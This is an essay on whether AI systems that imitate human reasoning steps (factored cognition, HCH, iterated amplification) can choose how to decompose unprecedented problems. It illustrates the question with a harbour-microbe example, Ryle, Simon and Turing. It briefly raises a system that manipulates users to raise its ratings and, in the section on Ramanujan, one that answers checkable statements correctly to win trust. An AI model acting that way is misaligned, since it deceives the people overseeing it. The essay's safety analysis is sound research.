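# Whether choosing how to break down an unprecedented problem is itself an unprecedented step

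## Imitating human reasoning steps, and what it means to break a problem down

Imitation learning means training a system to do what human demonstrators did, without giving it a goal to maximise. In AI safety research, it underlies one proposal for building machines that are very capable and safe. The machine copies the small steps in human reasoning, so it can handle a problem no human has faced by taking steps that humans have taken many times. The objection is that someone or something still has to choose the steps. If the problem is new, the right way to break it down may also be new, in which case no human example shows the machine how to break it down.

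### Learning from demonstrations

Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the usual set-up for robots and game characters. An expert, often a person with a joystick, carries out a task while software records each situation and what the expert did in it. Such a recording is a demonstration. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats the recordings as ordinary training data. Given M recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a, it searches for the parameters θ that make

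(1/M) Σ ℓ(a, f(s, θ))

as small as possible, where f(s, θ) is the learner's output in situation s and ℓ is a penalty for differing from the expert. The formula has no term for whether the task went well. Written reasoning can serve as a recording too: the situation is the question plus everything on the page so far, and the action is the next line.

The missing term appeals to people who worry about what a powerful machine might do in pursuit of a goal. One alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what people value from their behaviour and then has a machine optimise for it. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that on hard tasks this requires a model of human thinking good enough to predict what people would prefer if they had fewer mental limitations. No data can determine such a model, because nobody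 observes the true preferences. A small error in the estimate matters more once a machine optimises hard for it. Their example is user satisfaction, which is a decent proxy for long-run benefit until a system learns to raise its ratings by manipulating users.

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and training pushes an imitator towards good imitations. An earlier post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that because human decisions come out of planning, a competent imitator should end up with a planner inside it, and planners are what people were worried about. Cohen and Hutter answer arguments like this by saying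 that human planning is a bit lazy and never involves taking over the world just to be sure, so a planner that did so would predict people badly. That seems right for situations like those in the training data, but it is less reassuring elsewhere.

### Where the demonstrations run out

A reader replying to an online post of the argument, *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe*, accepted the conclusion but disputed this step. The reader wrote that humans have never taken over the world because none has had the means, so there is "zero data" on what a person would do with them. This objection is about coverage, the extent to which the demonstrations include situations like the one the imitator now faces. A comment under another post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, raises the related worry that people themselves may not be safe in extreme circumstances. If they are not, a perfect copy would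 not be either, and better coverage would not help.

Robotics has many more ordinary examples. Yoon and Seo (2026), in *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, attribute distribution shift to expert demonstrations covering too little of an environment. In a state absent from training, the imitator cannot plan a proper action. Even an ordinary object can be a problem. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a robot may recognise a new cup and still not know how to grip it. Errors also compound. Santana describes a learner that misjudges a turn, ends up somewhere the expert never went, acts worse there, and drifts further off.

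Engineers have ways to fix this. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the learner acts on its own, an expert labels each state it reached with the right action, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. DAgger beat plain behavioural cloning in a kart-racing game and in Super Mario Bros. Yoon and Seo instead add supplementary demonstrations and let the system adapt while it runs. But DAgger works because the expert already knows what to do in the states the learner reaches. When no human has faced a situation, a human can still suggest an action, but it is a guess, because nobody has a record of handling such a case well.

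### Copying the steps in place of the decision

The proposed remedy is to imitate individual reasoning steps instead of whole decisions. Nobody has made this particular decision, but people have compared costs, read statutes, estimated quantities and checked each other's arithmetic many times. A system could learn these steps from demonstrations and combine them. Proponents also hope that people could inspect the sequence of steps, and that any bad outcome would have to result from steps that people individually endorse.

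Linking reasoning steps together requires a decomposition, which is a choice of sub-questions, their order, their size, and how their answers combine. The size of the steps is called granularity. "Is this bridge safe?" is a coarse step, and "What load does this bolt carry?" is a fine one.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents a task as a graph in which each node is one use of a skill and each arrow carries the output of one node into the next. The arrows constrain the order of the steps, and where several arrows meet, the solver has to combine results from separate branches. In the paper's examples, the graph comes with the task. Building a search tree from the numbers 1, 2 and 3, for instance, means inserting 1, then 2, then 3. When a problem is unprecedented, someone has to work out the graph as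 well.

Four ideas from the literature recur in arguments about who draws it.

Factored cognition is the idea of solving a hard problem through many small, mostly independent pieces of reasoning. The non-profit Ought imagined workers who have fifteen minutes each. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the example of 351 × 5019. The first worker asks for several smaller results, including 300 × 5019, and combines the answers. The worker who calculates 300 × 5019 sees only that question. Workers can also pass along pointers to material that is too long to read in the time, without reading it themselves. Ought warns that a worker who "chooses a bad decomposition", and fails to say how far to trust the result, can spoil the final answer.

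HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is the idealised version of imitating human reasoning steps. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), Paul Christiano imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. One commenter described how this might work for a mathematical conjecture. The top Hugh cannot prove it but could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he sends those to copies. The copy who receives A asks for three smaller lemmas, and this continues until the copies receive lemmas they can prove themselves. They then pass the proofs back up. This example depends on the top Hugh thinking of A, B and C, and people who have studied HCH disagree about whether he would.

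Iterated amplification is a training method with HCH as its ideal limit. Christiano and colleagues start with a human and an untrained model. The human takes a question, gives sub-questions to copies of the model, and combines their answers into a final answer. The model is then trained to reproduce the answers of this human-plus-model team, which makes the next team a little stronger, and the cycle repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the imitative form as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), a human answering with access to M. The finished model gives the team's answers using whatever internal process it has learned, so the steps that people endorsed shape its training but may not appear in its reasoning.

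The 2018 experiments used five small algorithmic tasks. One was to find where an item ends up after k rounds of the same shuffle of up to 64 items. The decomposition finds the item's position after half the rounds, then applies the same number of rounds again, with one extra round if k is odd. The method needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposer per task, while a model learning from correct final answers needed tens of millions of examples. This suggests that learning to split a problem can take much less data than learning to solve it. However, a hand-written program did the splitting, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

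A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer. Developers usually teach it in two stages. The model first imitates worked solutions, then practises with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the skills in a worked solution, such as substituting one expression into another, from the routing, which is the choice of which earlier result to use and where to use it. When each problem comes with only one worked solution, skills and routing nearly always occur together, and a model can fit the examples perfectly without learning to tell them apart. Such a model does worse when it has to combine familiar steps in an unfamiliar way. In their account, reinforcement learning repairs much of this. But it requires a way to check answers,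 and it gives the system something to maximise, which those who favour imitation on safety grounds wanted to avoid.

### Three senses of "unprecedented"

People call a problem unprecedented for different reasons. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapt Margaret Boden's work on creativity to distinguish three kinds of novelty in *OMEGA*, a set of mathematics problems for testing language models. Their examples apply well here.

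In the mildest sense, an unprecedented problem is a new instance of a familiar kind. For example, a learner who has counted the rectangles that fit among the sides and diagonals of an octagon may next have to count them for a twelve-sided figure. There are more rectangles to count, but the method is the same.

The next case is a new combination of known steps. For example, a learner who has practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, finding the roots of polynomials might be asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Knowing each step does not guarantee being able to combine them, even when someone else has chosen the sequence. He et al. trained small language models on single insertions into data structures and single deletions from them. The models often improved at these operations but showed little or no gain on tasks that interleaved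 the two, even though those tasks listed every operation in order. Training on the interleaved tasks improved performance on them and kept performance on single operations at about the level that dedicated practice gave.

In the strongest sense, an unprecedented step is a new kind of step. In the *OMEGA* example, a learner knows how to list cases to count the words that can be made from a limited supply of letters. The test problem asks for the number of words of length n that can be made from three letters, each available n − 1 times. Listing cases doesn't work when n isn't fixed. A better method is to count all 3ⁿ strings and subtract the three that repeat one letter n times, which gives 3ⁿ − 3. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), which also builds on Boden, describes this kind of step as changing the rules or assumptions that determine which solutions are allowed.

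The last category is hard to apply, though, because whether a step counts as new depends on the collection of demonstrations and on how finely one divides the reasoning. Counting too much and then subtracting is a standard trick in combinatorics, so it is a new kind of step only for a learner whose examples left it out. If "count everything" and "subtract the bad ones" are treated as separate steps, both are elementary, and the trick looks like a new combination of old steps.

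### The harbour

The choice of how to break down a problem can matter a great deal, as an invented example shows. A company offers a coastal city a microbe engineered to eat the plastic that fills its harbour. Nobody has released such an organism before, so there are no demonstrations of a council making this decision, well or badly. The city council consults a system that imitates human reasoning steps.

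Suppose the system breaks the decision into three questions: what the microbe costs, whether it works, and whether releasing it is legal. The microbe costs 4 million a year, compared with 11 million for the boats that now skim the water. In tank tests it cleared most of the floating film within a season. The permits are in order. The system combines these answers by the usual rule for a purchase, which is to go ahead if all three are satisfactory, and recommends release.

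Now suppose the system starts with the question of whether the city could recall the microbe if it regretted the release. The city could not, because the microbe breeds and the harbour opens onto the sea. The next question is therefore what the city would lose by waiting two years for trials in a closed basin. It would lose the saving on the boats and put up with some dirty beaches, so the system recommends waiting.

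These sub-questions are all ordinary. Officials routinely ask about price and permits, and people thinking of demolishing an old building usually consider that it can't be undone. Every answer under both decompositions can be correct, and no answer contradicts another, but the recommendation reversed because the two decompositions contain different questions.

Adding the recall question to the first list does not settle the decision either. If it comes fourth and the system counts votes, release wins three to one; if a "no" on recall works as a veto, release is rejected. How finely a question is split can also change the outcome. "Does it work?" gets a yes, but if it is split into which plastics the microbe works on, at what water temperature, and what it eats once the litter is gone, somebody may think of the fishing nets and the cable insulation. Christiano and colleagues sketch a decomposition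 for a comparable civic problem, choosing between two designs for a transit system, with branches for usefulness, total cost and a general search for risks. A general search for risks would probably turn up the recall problem in the harbour too, but as one item to weigh against 7 million a year, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that such weighing takes value judgments.

So the choice of decomposition can decide the answer even when every step is familiar. In this example, the choice may or may not be new, depending on the system's demonstrations. If they included many irreversible decisions, about buildings, dams or long leases, the system might put the recall question first out of habit, and the harbour would be only a new instance of a known kind. If they came from routine purchasing, the system would have no such habit to copy.

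The question is whether choosing how to break down an unprecedented problem is itself an unprecedented step, and in which of the three senses. Conceptual argument can establish what the objection has to assume. Mathematics is relevant because a proof breaks a problem into steps that can be counted, and some proofs need a lemma that nothing in the original statement suggests. Experiments with people can show whether those who can answer the sub-questions also find them. With language models, researchers can change only the part that splits the problem while keeping the part that answers fixed, or vary the size of the steps and see where errors build up. AI systems also now work on previously unsolved problems, and researchers can examine who broke them down.

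## The argument that the choice is new, and where it can fail

The objection generalises from cases like the harbour, where the recommendation depended on which questions the system asked. As a numbered argument it runs:

1. People can rely on an imitator only where the demonstrations cover its situation.
2. To handle a problem through familiar steps, the system has to choose a decomposition.
3. When a problem is unprecedented, a good choice of decomposition depends on the features that make it unprecedented.
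4. So the demonstrations do not cover the choice, and people cannot rely on the imitator to make it.

The premise about coverage is more or less plausible depending on how strictly one reads "cover". No council has ever asked what this microbe costs, because the microbe is new. If the demonstrations had to include that exact question, they would cover none of the steps, and imitating steps would fail before anyone had to choose between them. But the objection grants that asking a price is a familiar step and denies that choosing to ask it here is familiar. "Cover" therefore has to mean that the demonstrations include situations that are alike in the respects that matter. The premise is hard to dispute on that reading, but the conclusion has to use the same reading, so anyone making the objection must show that no past choice of questions resembles the harbour choice in the respects that matter.

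The premise that the system must choose a decomposition holds as long as "choose" includes acting from habit. A system that had learned from routine purchases would list price, effectiveness and permits without considering anything else. Habit would have determined the list, but the list would affect the answer just as much as if the system had weighed it against alternatives.

Most of the disagreement is about the premise that a good choice depends on the problem's new features. At the harbour, the new features are that the organism eats plastic and that nobody has released one before. The recall question matters because the council could not take the microbe back, which would also be true if it ate algae. Irreversible decisions are not new, so the premise is false for this question.

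The objection is more convincing for another question from the example, which is what the microbe eats once the litter is gone. Somebody thinks of fishing nets and cable insulation only because this organism eats plastic. A defender of imitation could fairly reply that people who bring in a predator to control a pest also ask what it will eat when the pest runs out, but the resemblance is slight enough that a sensible official might miss it. So the premise can hold for one sub-question of a problem and fail for the next. The objection is therefore too strong as a claim about all unprecedented problems, though it could still be right about particular ones.

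### The regress

A natural response is to have the system first work out how to break down a decision of this kind, before it considers the microbe. This is a meta-question, meaning a question about how to approach another question. But answering it step by step also takes sub-questions, such as which past decisions were similar and what went wrong in them, and someone has to choose those too. If every choice of sub-questions must come out of an earlier round of sub-questions, there is no first round, and the system never reaches the question of the microbe's price.

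The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) gave this regress its general form in *Knowing How and Knowing That*. He argued against the view that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers some suitable rule or truth. People can consider things well or badly, so on that view considering something intelligently would require considering something else first, and no intelligent act could ever begin. Ryle compares this to a world where nobody can get a loan because nobody has any money.

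One of his examples is a poor chess player who learns by heart every rule and tactical maxim his opponent can think of, and goes on playing badly. The right maxim may not come to mind when he needs it, and if it does, he may not see that it applies, or how. Another example, from Lewis Carroll, is a pupil who accepts the premises of an argument but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds a further premise, that if those premises are true then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too and still cannot see it, and no number of extra premises will help. The harbour system could fail in the same way. Its designers could give it the rule "ask first whether you can undo it", but it might never apply the rule to the microbe, because it might class the microbe as supplies, which a city can stop buying.

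Rafael Harth, who has written a series of posts on factored cognition, makes the related point that schemes such as HCH each contain one step that, by definition, they do not decompose. In HCH, that step is whatever the human does with a question once the copies' answers are available. In debate, where two AI systems argue and a human judges, it is the human's verdict on the final claim. Both steps happen inside a person's head. Finding a sub-question can also be such a step. In Harth's example, someone multiplying 12 by 17 mentally thinks of "10 × 17", a smaller problem, and cannot observe how the thought arose.

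So the regress shows that some choices about what to ask next do not come from further step-by-step reasoning, but not that those choices are new. For Ryle, the regress ends in skill. A good chess player plays in accordance with the maxims without consulting them. An imitator might learn such a skill from examples. Ryle's account of teaching gives this idea some support, because he thinks people acquire skills through exercises, criticism and example, never by accumulating truths.

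But he also distinguishes training from drill. Drill, which works on circus seals, produces blind habit. A trained person learns to recognise and correct their own mistakes, and so can improve on the instructions. Behavioural cloning supplies examples without criticism, which sounds more like drill. DAgger, with its expert corrections, comes closer to training. Only experiments can show whether a given machine acquires a blind habit or a skill.

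### General methods for new problems

People have long given each other general advice about unfamiliar problems, so choosing sub-questions for a new problem may be a familiar step when described more generally. *How to Solve It*, by the mathematician George Polya, is the best-known collection of such advice. It suggests recalling a related problem, solving part of the problem, keeping part of the condition and dropping the rest, or, when stuck, imagining a more accessible problem of the same sort. Mathematicians have applied this advice to many problems that were new at the time, so a system that had seen enough of their work would have seen people split new problems many times.

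At the harbour, though, the advice gives the council little help in choosing. A council looking for a related problem may think of its contract for the skimming boats and ask about price, performance and permits. Or it may think of demolishing an old building and ask whether it could undo the decision. Both are reasonable answers to Polya's question, and they lead to opposite recommendations. Dropping part of the condition doesn't help until someone decides which part to drop. Like Ryle's chess player, the council has the maxims but still needs the judgment to apply them.

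Means-ends analysis is more definite, and a computer can run it. The program compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference, and looks up an action that tends to reduce it. If the action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a sub-goal. Herbert Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, lists what the General Problem Solver, a program of this type that he developed with Allen Newell and others, needs before it can start:

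- a description of the solution, or a test for having reached it;
- terms for describing the starting state, the goal and the states in between;
- the available actions, with the conditions for using each;
- a set of differences between states, with tests for detecting them;
- a table of which actions help with which differences.

Given all this, the program can generate sub-goals without further help. For the harbour, the obvious difference is the plastic in the water, and the table would list the boats and the microbe as ways to reduce it. But if nobody included "the city can still change its mind" among the terms for describing states, the program cannot detect that releasing the microbe would change this, so it never generates a sub-goal about recalling the microbe. The method is the same for every problem, but a person has to supply the terms and the table, and a new problem may need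 new ones.

Simon considers the objection that the real problem-solving happens while someone is giving a problem its structure. He replies, as he and Newell had earlier, that if this were right, a person given several tasks of the same kind in a row would find only the first one a problem, because the structure would carry over to the rest. He concedes that structuring takes up much of the effort. His reply counts against the claim that problem-solving consists only of structuring, but it is less reassuring about an unprecedented problem, which is the first in its series.

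### How finely to describe the choice

The appeal to general methods works by describing the choice in general terms, and one can describe any choice that way. Nobody has ever decided what to ask about releasing a plastic-eating microbe into this particular bay, but people decide what to ask about things they can't undo every week, and they decide what to ask about something many times a day. An objector can therefore make any choice new by describing it narrowly enough, and a defender can make it old by describing it broadly enough. Calling the choice new or old in this way doesn't tell us whether the imitator will choose well.

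A description helps predict this if the demonstrations include cases that fit it and most of those cases called for the same kind of question. "Something you can't undo" meets both conditions, because it makes sense to ask what would be lost by waiting whether the subject is a dam, a demolition or a microbe. "A decision" fits many demonstrations, but no particular question follows from it. "Releasing a plastic-eating microbe" is specific enough to determine the questions, but no demonstrations fit it. The choice is new in a way that matters for reliability when no description between these two levels of detail meets both conditions.

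Even when the demonstrations contain the right precedent, the system may follow the wrong one. Training determines which cases the system treats as alike, and its designers can't simply dictate the grouping. A system trained on purchasing records and an occasional demolition might well group the microbe with the boats, since both come with a supplier, a price and a service contract. Kong and colleagues describe models that fit all their worked solutions without separating skills from routing, which is a reason to take this risk seriously.

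### Steps small enough for any problem

Another way to meet the objection is to make the steps so small that the same few suit every problem. Alan Turing did this for calculation in 1936. He imagined a person calculating on a strip of paper divided into squares, and he split the work into operations so elementary that it is hard to imagine dividing them further. At any moment the person can see a limited number of squares and is in one of a finite number of states of mind. The visible symbols and the state of mind together determine the next operation. The person changes at most one symbol, or shifts attention to a nearby square, and may change state of mind.

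Turing described a second version for readers uneasy about states of mind, in which the person does one step at a sitting and leaves written instructions for the next. Ought's arrangement, in which each worker has fifteen minutes, is a looser version of this.

A clerk could carry out a calculation that nobody had ever done just by reading, writing and moving along, which are about as familiar as steps can be. But the clerk also needs a table specifying what to do for each state and symbol, which is what people now call the program. Suppose there are five states and two symbols, and the clerk looks at one square at a time. The table then has ten entries. Each entry gives a symbol to write (two options), a move to the left, to the right or nowhere (three options), and the next state (five options), so there are thirty ways to fill in each entry. That makes 30¹⁰ possible tables, or about 590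 trillion, which all use the same steps and differ only in how they arrange them. Making the steps this small therefore moves the novelty from the steps into the program.

Turing also gave a reason to think that one program will not always be enough. He proved that no single program can correctly determine, for every possible machine of his type, whether it will go on printing digits forever. He added that, as far as anyone then knew, people might be able to work out as many of the answers as they liked, but would at some point need an essentially new method to go further. The clerk carrying out that new method would still only be reading and writing symbols. A system could also try one program after another until something worked, but that would be brute-force search rather than imitation.

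### Problems whose parts turn up along the way

Nobody has to write the whole program before starting, however. Simon writes mainly about what he calls ill-structured problems, which include problems whose parts nobody can list at the outset. His first example is an architect designing an original house, where the possible materials alone range from field stone and plexiglass to camel hides and ice. The architect discovers the parts while working. "House" brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, "structure" brings to mind roofing and utilities, and "utilities" brings to mind heating, so the architect looks up how cold it gets outside. At any moment the architect is working on a small, fairly well-defined problem, while continually recognizing familiar features and recalling what they know about them.

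Simon finds the same pattern in an account of how the British Admiralty designed battleships in the early twentieth century. The First Sea Lord set out the speed, range, guns and armour in general terms. Naval constructors drew an approximate hull, then called in the engineers to place the machinery and the ordnance staff to place the guns. The torpedo and electrical departments came next, and some fourteen departments had a say in the final details. Each had a reasonably clear task. Where their requirements clashed, they met and agreed on compromises.

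This seems to be the best answer to the objection. Instead of choosing a complete decomposition for a new problem all at once, a system makes many small choices of the form "this looks familiar, so consider that". The harbour system might start with the price, find in the supplier's quotation that the city never has to restock because the microbe breeds, and connect breeding with things people have had trouble stopping. The recall question would then come up, though late, without anyone having had to foresee it.

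The choice of how to break down the problem might also never come up. Simon warns that some criteria stay dormant because nothing in the process brings them to mind, and that later work can undo an earlier solution without anyone noticing. The order of the steps also matters, so an architect who starts with the façade will produce a different house from one who starts with the rooms. Simon also observes that problem-solvers fit new information into categories they already have, which tends to preserve existing ways of framing a problem. For example, a price quotation for microbes looks much like one for boats, and a city council has no department for organisms that reproduce. The Admiralty had an advantage because it had built many battleships, and its departments reflected a way of dividing the work that had succeeded before.

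Simon nevertheless saw no reason to think AI would need a new kind of mechanism for such problems. He thought the programs of 1973 mainly lacked a very large memory that could keep changing the problem as they worked. Language models now have something like that memory, but its contents depend on what people wrote down.

### Choices nobody made and choices nobody recorded

A choice can be missing from the demonstrations because no human ever made it, or because people made it and the record leaves it out. Suppose a council once planned to dam a valley, and an engineer asked over lunch whether anyone could ever drain it again. The council dropped the plan because of that question, but the minutes give only the cost, the capacity and the legal advice. A system that learned from the minutes would never see the question. When this system failed at the harbour, the failure would look like evidence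 that the choice was unprecedented, even though the engineer had already made it and the minutes had left it out.

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, argue that written mathematics is full of such gaps. For simple problems, such as school algebra, a textbook solution follows the process by which a person would find it. For hard ones, they represent the process as

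q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)

where q is the question, the z's are thoughts that the author never publishes, the s's are the written steps and a is the answer. They call the sequence of unpublished thoughts a "meta chain-of-thought". An ordinary chain of thought corresponds to the written steps, and a model that trains on solutions sees only those.

Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. It starts with a finite set of points, no three on one line. A line through one of the points turns clockwise until it meets another point, then turns about that point until it meets the next, and so on forever. Can the starting point and line be chosen so that every point is the pivot infinitely often?

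A line with about half the points on each side works as the starting line, and it keeps that balance as it turns. Any other point has a fixed line through it that also halves the set. At some moment the turning line is parallel to that fixed line. Two parallel lines that divide the points in the same way must be the same line, so the turning line passes through the chosen point. The same argument applies on every later turn.

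The proof is a few sentences long and uses no advanced theory, yet only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it. According to Xiang and colleagues, most tried standard approaches without success, such as working from the convex hull (the outline around the points) or from graph theory. Those who succeeded experimented with the geometry. It is hard to see why anyone would start by halving the points without already knowing how the line will move. The solution is easy to find online, but there is very little discussion of why the usual approaches fail. An imitator could learn to write "take a line that halves the points" without learning how anyone thought of it.

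They also point to results on a benchmark of competition problems. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before answering, beat the other models of 2024, and the gap mostly widened as the problems got harder. The other models wrote solutions about as long as the human ones, as one would expect if they had learned to imitate written solutions without the search that produced them. But OpenAI had also trained o1 with reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate the effect of missing records of that search from the effect of a different training method.

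If the trouble is missing records, people can keep better ones, including abandoned drafts, laboratory notebooks and recordings of experts thinking aloud. Theorists have also studied how much a learner gains from full reasoning traces. Xiang and colleagues propose training models on written-out searches and then using reinforcement learning. They would generate many of these searches with algorithms such as Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and favours those that score well. Defenders of imitation would prefer the human recordings, because the generated traces are not human demonstrations.

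Ryle would expect even those to be incomplete, because he thinks experts can show what they know by performing well but cannot put it into words. That may matter less than it seems, because an imitator needs to see which question the expert asked and what the expert was looking at, but can often manage without the expert's reasons. It has more difficulty when the expert relied on something that was never written down, such as a glance at the tide.

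Better records cannot supply a choice that nobody has made. A system that lacks precedents for the choice and one that learned from poor minutes will both ask the wrong questions, but improving the record can help tell them apart. One test is to give the harbour system the lunchtime conversation about the dam and a few hundred others like it. If it then asks about recall, people were already making the relevant kind of choice. If it still starts with the price, either it has failed to learn from the precedents or they are not similar enough to the harbour, and more conversations of the same kind probably won't help.

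## Whether a tree of human reasoners could find its own sub-questions

Better records help only with choices that somebody has already made. For choices nobody has made yet, defenders of imitation can turn to HCH, a tree of copies of a person who can together do an enormous amount of ordinary thinking. The copies can often answer a sensible sub-question, so most of the argument about HCH is over whether they would think of the right ones.

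### Yudkowsky's challenge

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which includes Christiano's replies, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined an agent whose copies each run for one day and then stop for good. Each copy starts out knowing only arithmetic but is bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, which describe how a slope changes, without computing the full table of them.

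Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation as his example because he could think of no everyday comparison that would explain it. People who have never studied calculus can get a feel for a second derivative from acceleration in a car. He doubts any such metaphor would explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for them to use it in an engineering design. Even if one existed, someone who didn't know calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

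The only way the agents could reach the invention is by following rules for moving symbols around, as Turing's clerk does, where the rules could add up to a program that is intelligent in its own right. Yudkowsky calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following written instructions. If the man ordered food this way, he couldn't make the order reflect his own taste. Yudkowsky argues that decent people who operate the parts of a program similarly can't make the program decent, because none of them understands what it is doing. So the agents can't reach the invention while understanding their work, and can reach it only by running a program whose aims nobody has checked.

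Christiano agreed that a system made of good parts isn't necessarily good. He planned to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat. He also agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for as long as they like, but he expected even people with little time to converge on good enough answers eventually. He thought the disagreement was really about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and he wanted to settle it by experiment. In the comments, a defender of the approach thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break up tasks like this one, and hoped for demonstrations within one or two years. Two years later, the defender wrote that there had been no demonstrations and that progress had been much slower than hoped.

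A lot depends on how long each reasoner has. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post found it plausible that large teams of scientists with a week each could reproduce any human intellectual progress, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week, even though their combined time would be about 190 years. Somebody with a week can spend a day or two learning what the others have found and still have time to add to it. Nobody can catch up in ten minutes, so the knowledge has to be spread over the whole arrangement, and the people in it become "human transistors".

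People who think of good sub-questions usually have a fair amount of the problem in mind, and a transistor does not.

### Ramanujan's houses

Alex Zhu raised a similar doubt in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, using the example of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, many of them completely new, and other mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them. Zhu accepts that step-by-step verbal reasoning is enough to check these results, but sees no reason to think it could have generated them.

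One of Zhu's examples is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n. The house numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to the right. If n is between 50 and 500, what are n and x?

Checking an answer takes only arithmetic. The condition simplifies to x² = n(n + 1)/2, and n = 288 with x = 204 satisfies it because both sides equal 41,616. A patient clerk could also find that answer by trying all 450 or so values of n. But Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, an expression of the form 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)), which gives the answer for every street on which the puzzle can be solved. When asked how he did it, he said he knew at once that the answer was a continued fraction, asked himself which one, and then the answer came to him.

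Ramanujan asked himself a good sub-question, "Which continued fraction?" Many mathematicians could have answered it if somebody had asked them, but he couldn't explain how he knew to ask it. A tree of clerks would find 288 and 204 by trial and might never learn that the general question existed.

The example is less damaging to HCH than it looks, though. The mathematicians who proved Ramanujan's results had to break those proofs into steps themselves, so ordinary experts could find decompositions once Ramanujan had given them the statements to prove.

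Zhu was writing about a stronger requirement, that HCH should be able to learn whatever an AI system under its supervision knows, even if that system proves theorems the way Ramanujan did. One reply to Zhu's post guessed that the tree would have to analyze such a system to work out why its methods succeed, which could take far more work than running it. The tree could more easily trust the system on its record. If the system has been right about a thousand statements that the tree could check, the tree can reasonably believe the next one of the same kind. But the tree would then be relying on the system's insight without learning it. The record could also mislead, since a system might answer the checkable statements correctly in order to gain trust.

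### The decomposition oracle

Rafael Harth makes the most detailed case that HCH would not find its own sub-questions. Harth starts by defining the difficulty of a statement as how hard a given person would find it to verify. An explanation of a statement is a list of other statements, plus the statement that together they imply the first one. A statement that is hard to verify directly may have an explanation made entirely of easy statements.

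An easy explanation doesn't help a reasoner who can't find it. Suppose there are a million candidate explanations for the right answer, only one is easy enough to use, and a reasoner has time to look at a hundred chosen at random. The reasoner has a one in ten thousand chance of success. If a helper handed over the right candidate, the reasoner would succeed every time. HCH doesn't have such a helper, which Harth calls a decomposition oracle.

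The proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, for example, is short once someone asks, "Given any finite list of primes, can I construct a prime that isn't on it?" Multiplying the listed primes together and adding one gives a number that none of them divides, so all of that number's prime factors are missing from the list. But many people who didn't already know the proof would never think to ask that question.

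Harth recognises that the model of picking from a million candidates is crude, because people rarely choose a whole decomposition at once. They ask something, work on it, and then ask something better, much as Simon's architect does. Harth therefore compares a person at the top of an HCH tree, who has one hour, with a single person who thinks for a hundred years. Both produce one sub-question at a time and adjust the next in light of the last answer. The person in the tree has the advantage of getting finished answers from copies, at least to questions that aren't too hard. But an hour allows only a limited number of rounds of asking and solving, which Harth calls the alternating problem, while a century allows millions.

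### What one answer is worth

How serious the limit is depends on how far each answer advances the reasoner. Harth imagines measuring progress on a problem with a number, where the reasoner solves the problem once that number reaches the problem's difficulty.

Answers to sub-questions clearly don't always resolve the same fraction of a problem's difficulty. If each resolved a tenth, ten answers would solve any problem, and an hour would be plenty. Harth tests this idea on three problems. The first is to rewrite 1/(a + bi), where i is the square root of −1, in the form c + di. Anyone who asks how to make the denominator real has nearly finished. The second is to prove that T² + T + I is not "nilpotent" for any linear operator T on seven-dimensional space. An operator is nilpotent if applying it enough times gives zero. Asking what "nilpotent" means is a small step. The third is Goldbach's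 conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody had proved when Harth wrote. Looking up a known fact about the gaps between primes gets the reasoner almost nowhere.

Harth's preferred alternative is that each answer adds a fixed fraction c of the progress already made, because people who understand a problem better ask better questions about it. A chess player who has studied several lines notices that one enemy bishop traps her queen in most of them, and so she asks how to deal with the bishop. She couldn't have asked that at the start. After t questions, progress is

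f(t) = (1 + c)ᵗ × f(0).

If c = 0.1, a person in the tree who gets through 50 questions in an hour multiplies their initial progress by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If the lone thinker considers each question for only a few seconds and gains a thousandth as much from it, then c = 0.0001, and they need about 48,000 questions to reach the same factor. At ten seconds a question and eight hours a day, that takes 17 days. After a million questions, just under a year into the century, the factor is around 10⁴³, which nobody should take literally.

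The person in the tree is still at 117. If a problem needs more than that, they fail even when every copy answers perfectly. They can't pass the whole problem to a copy, because the copy also has only an hour and starts from the same place. Good answers lower in the tree allow good answers all the way to the top only when the problem is below this level of difficulty.

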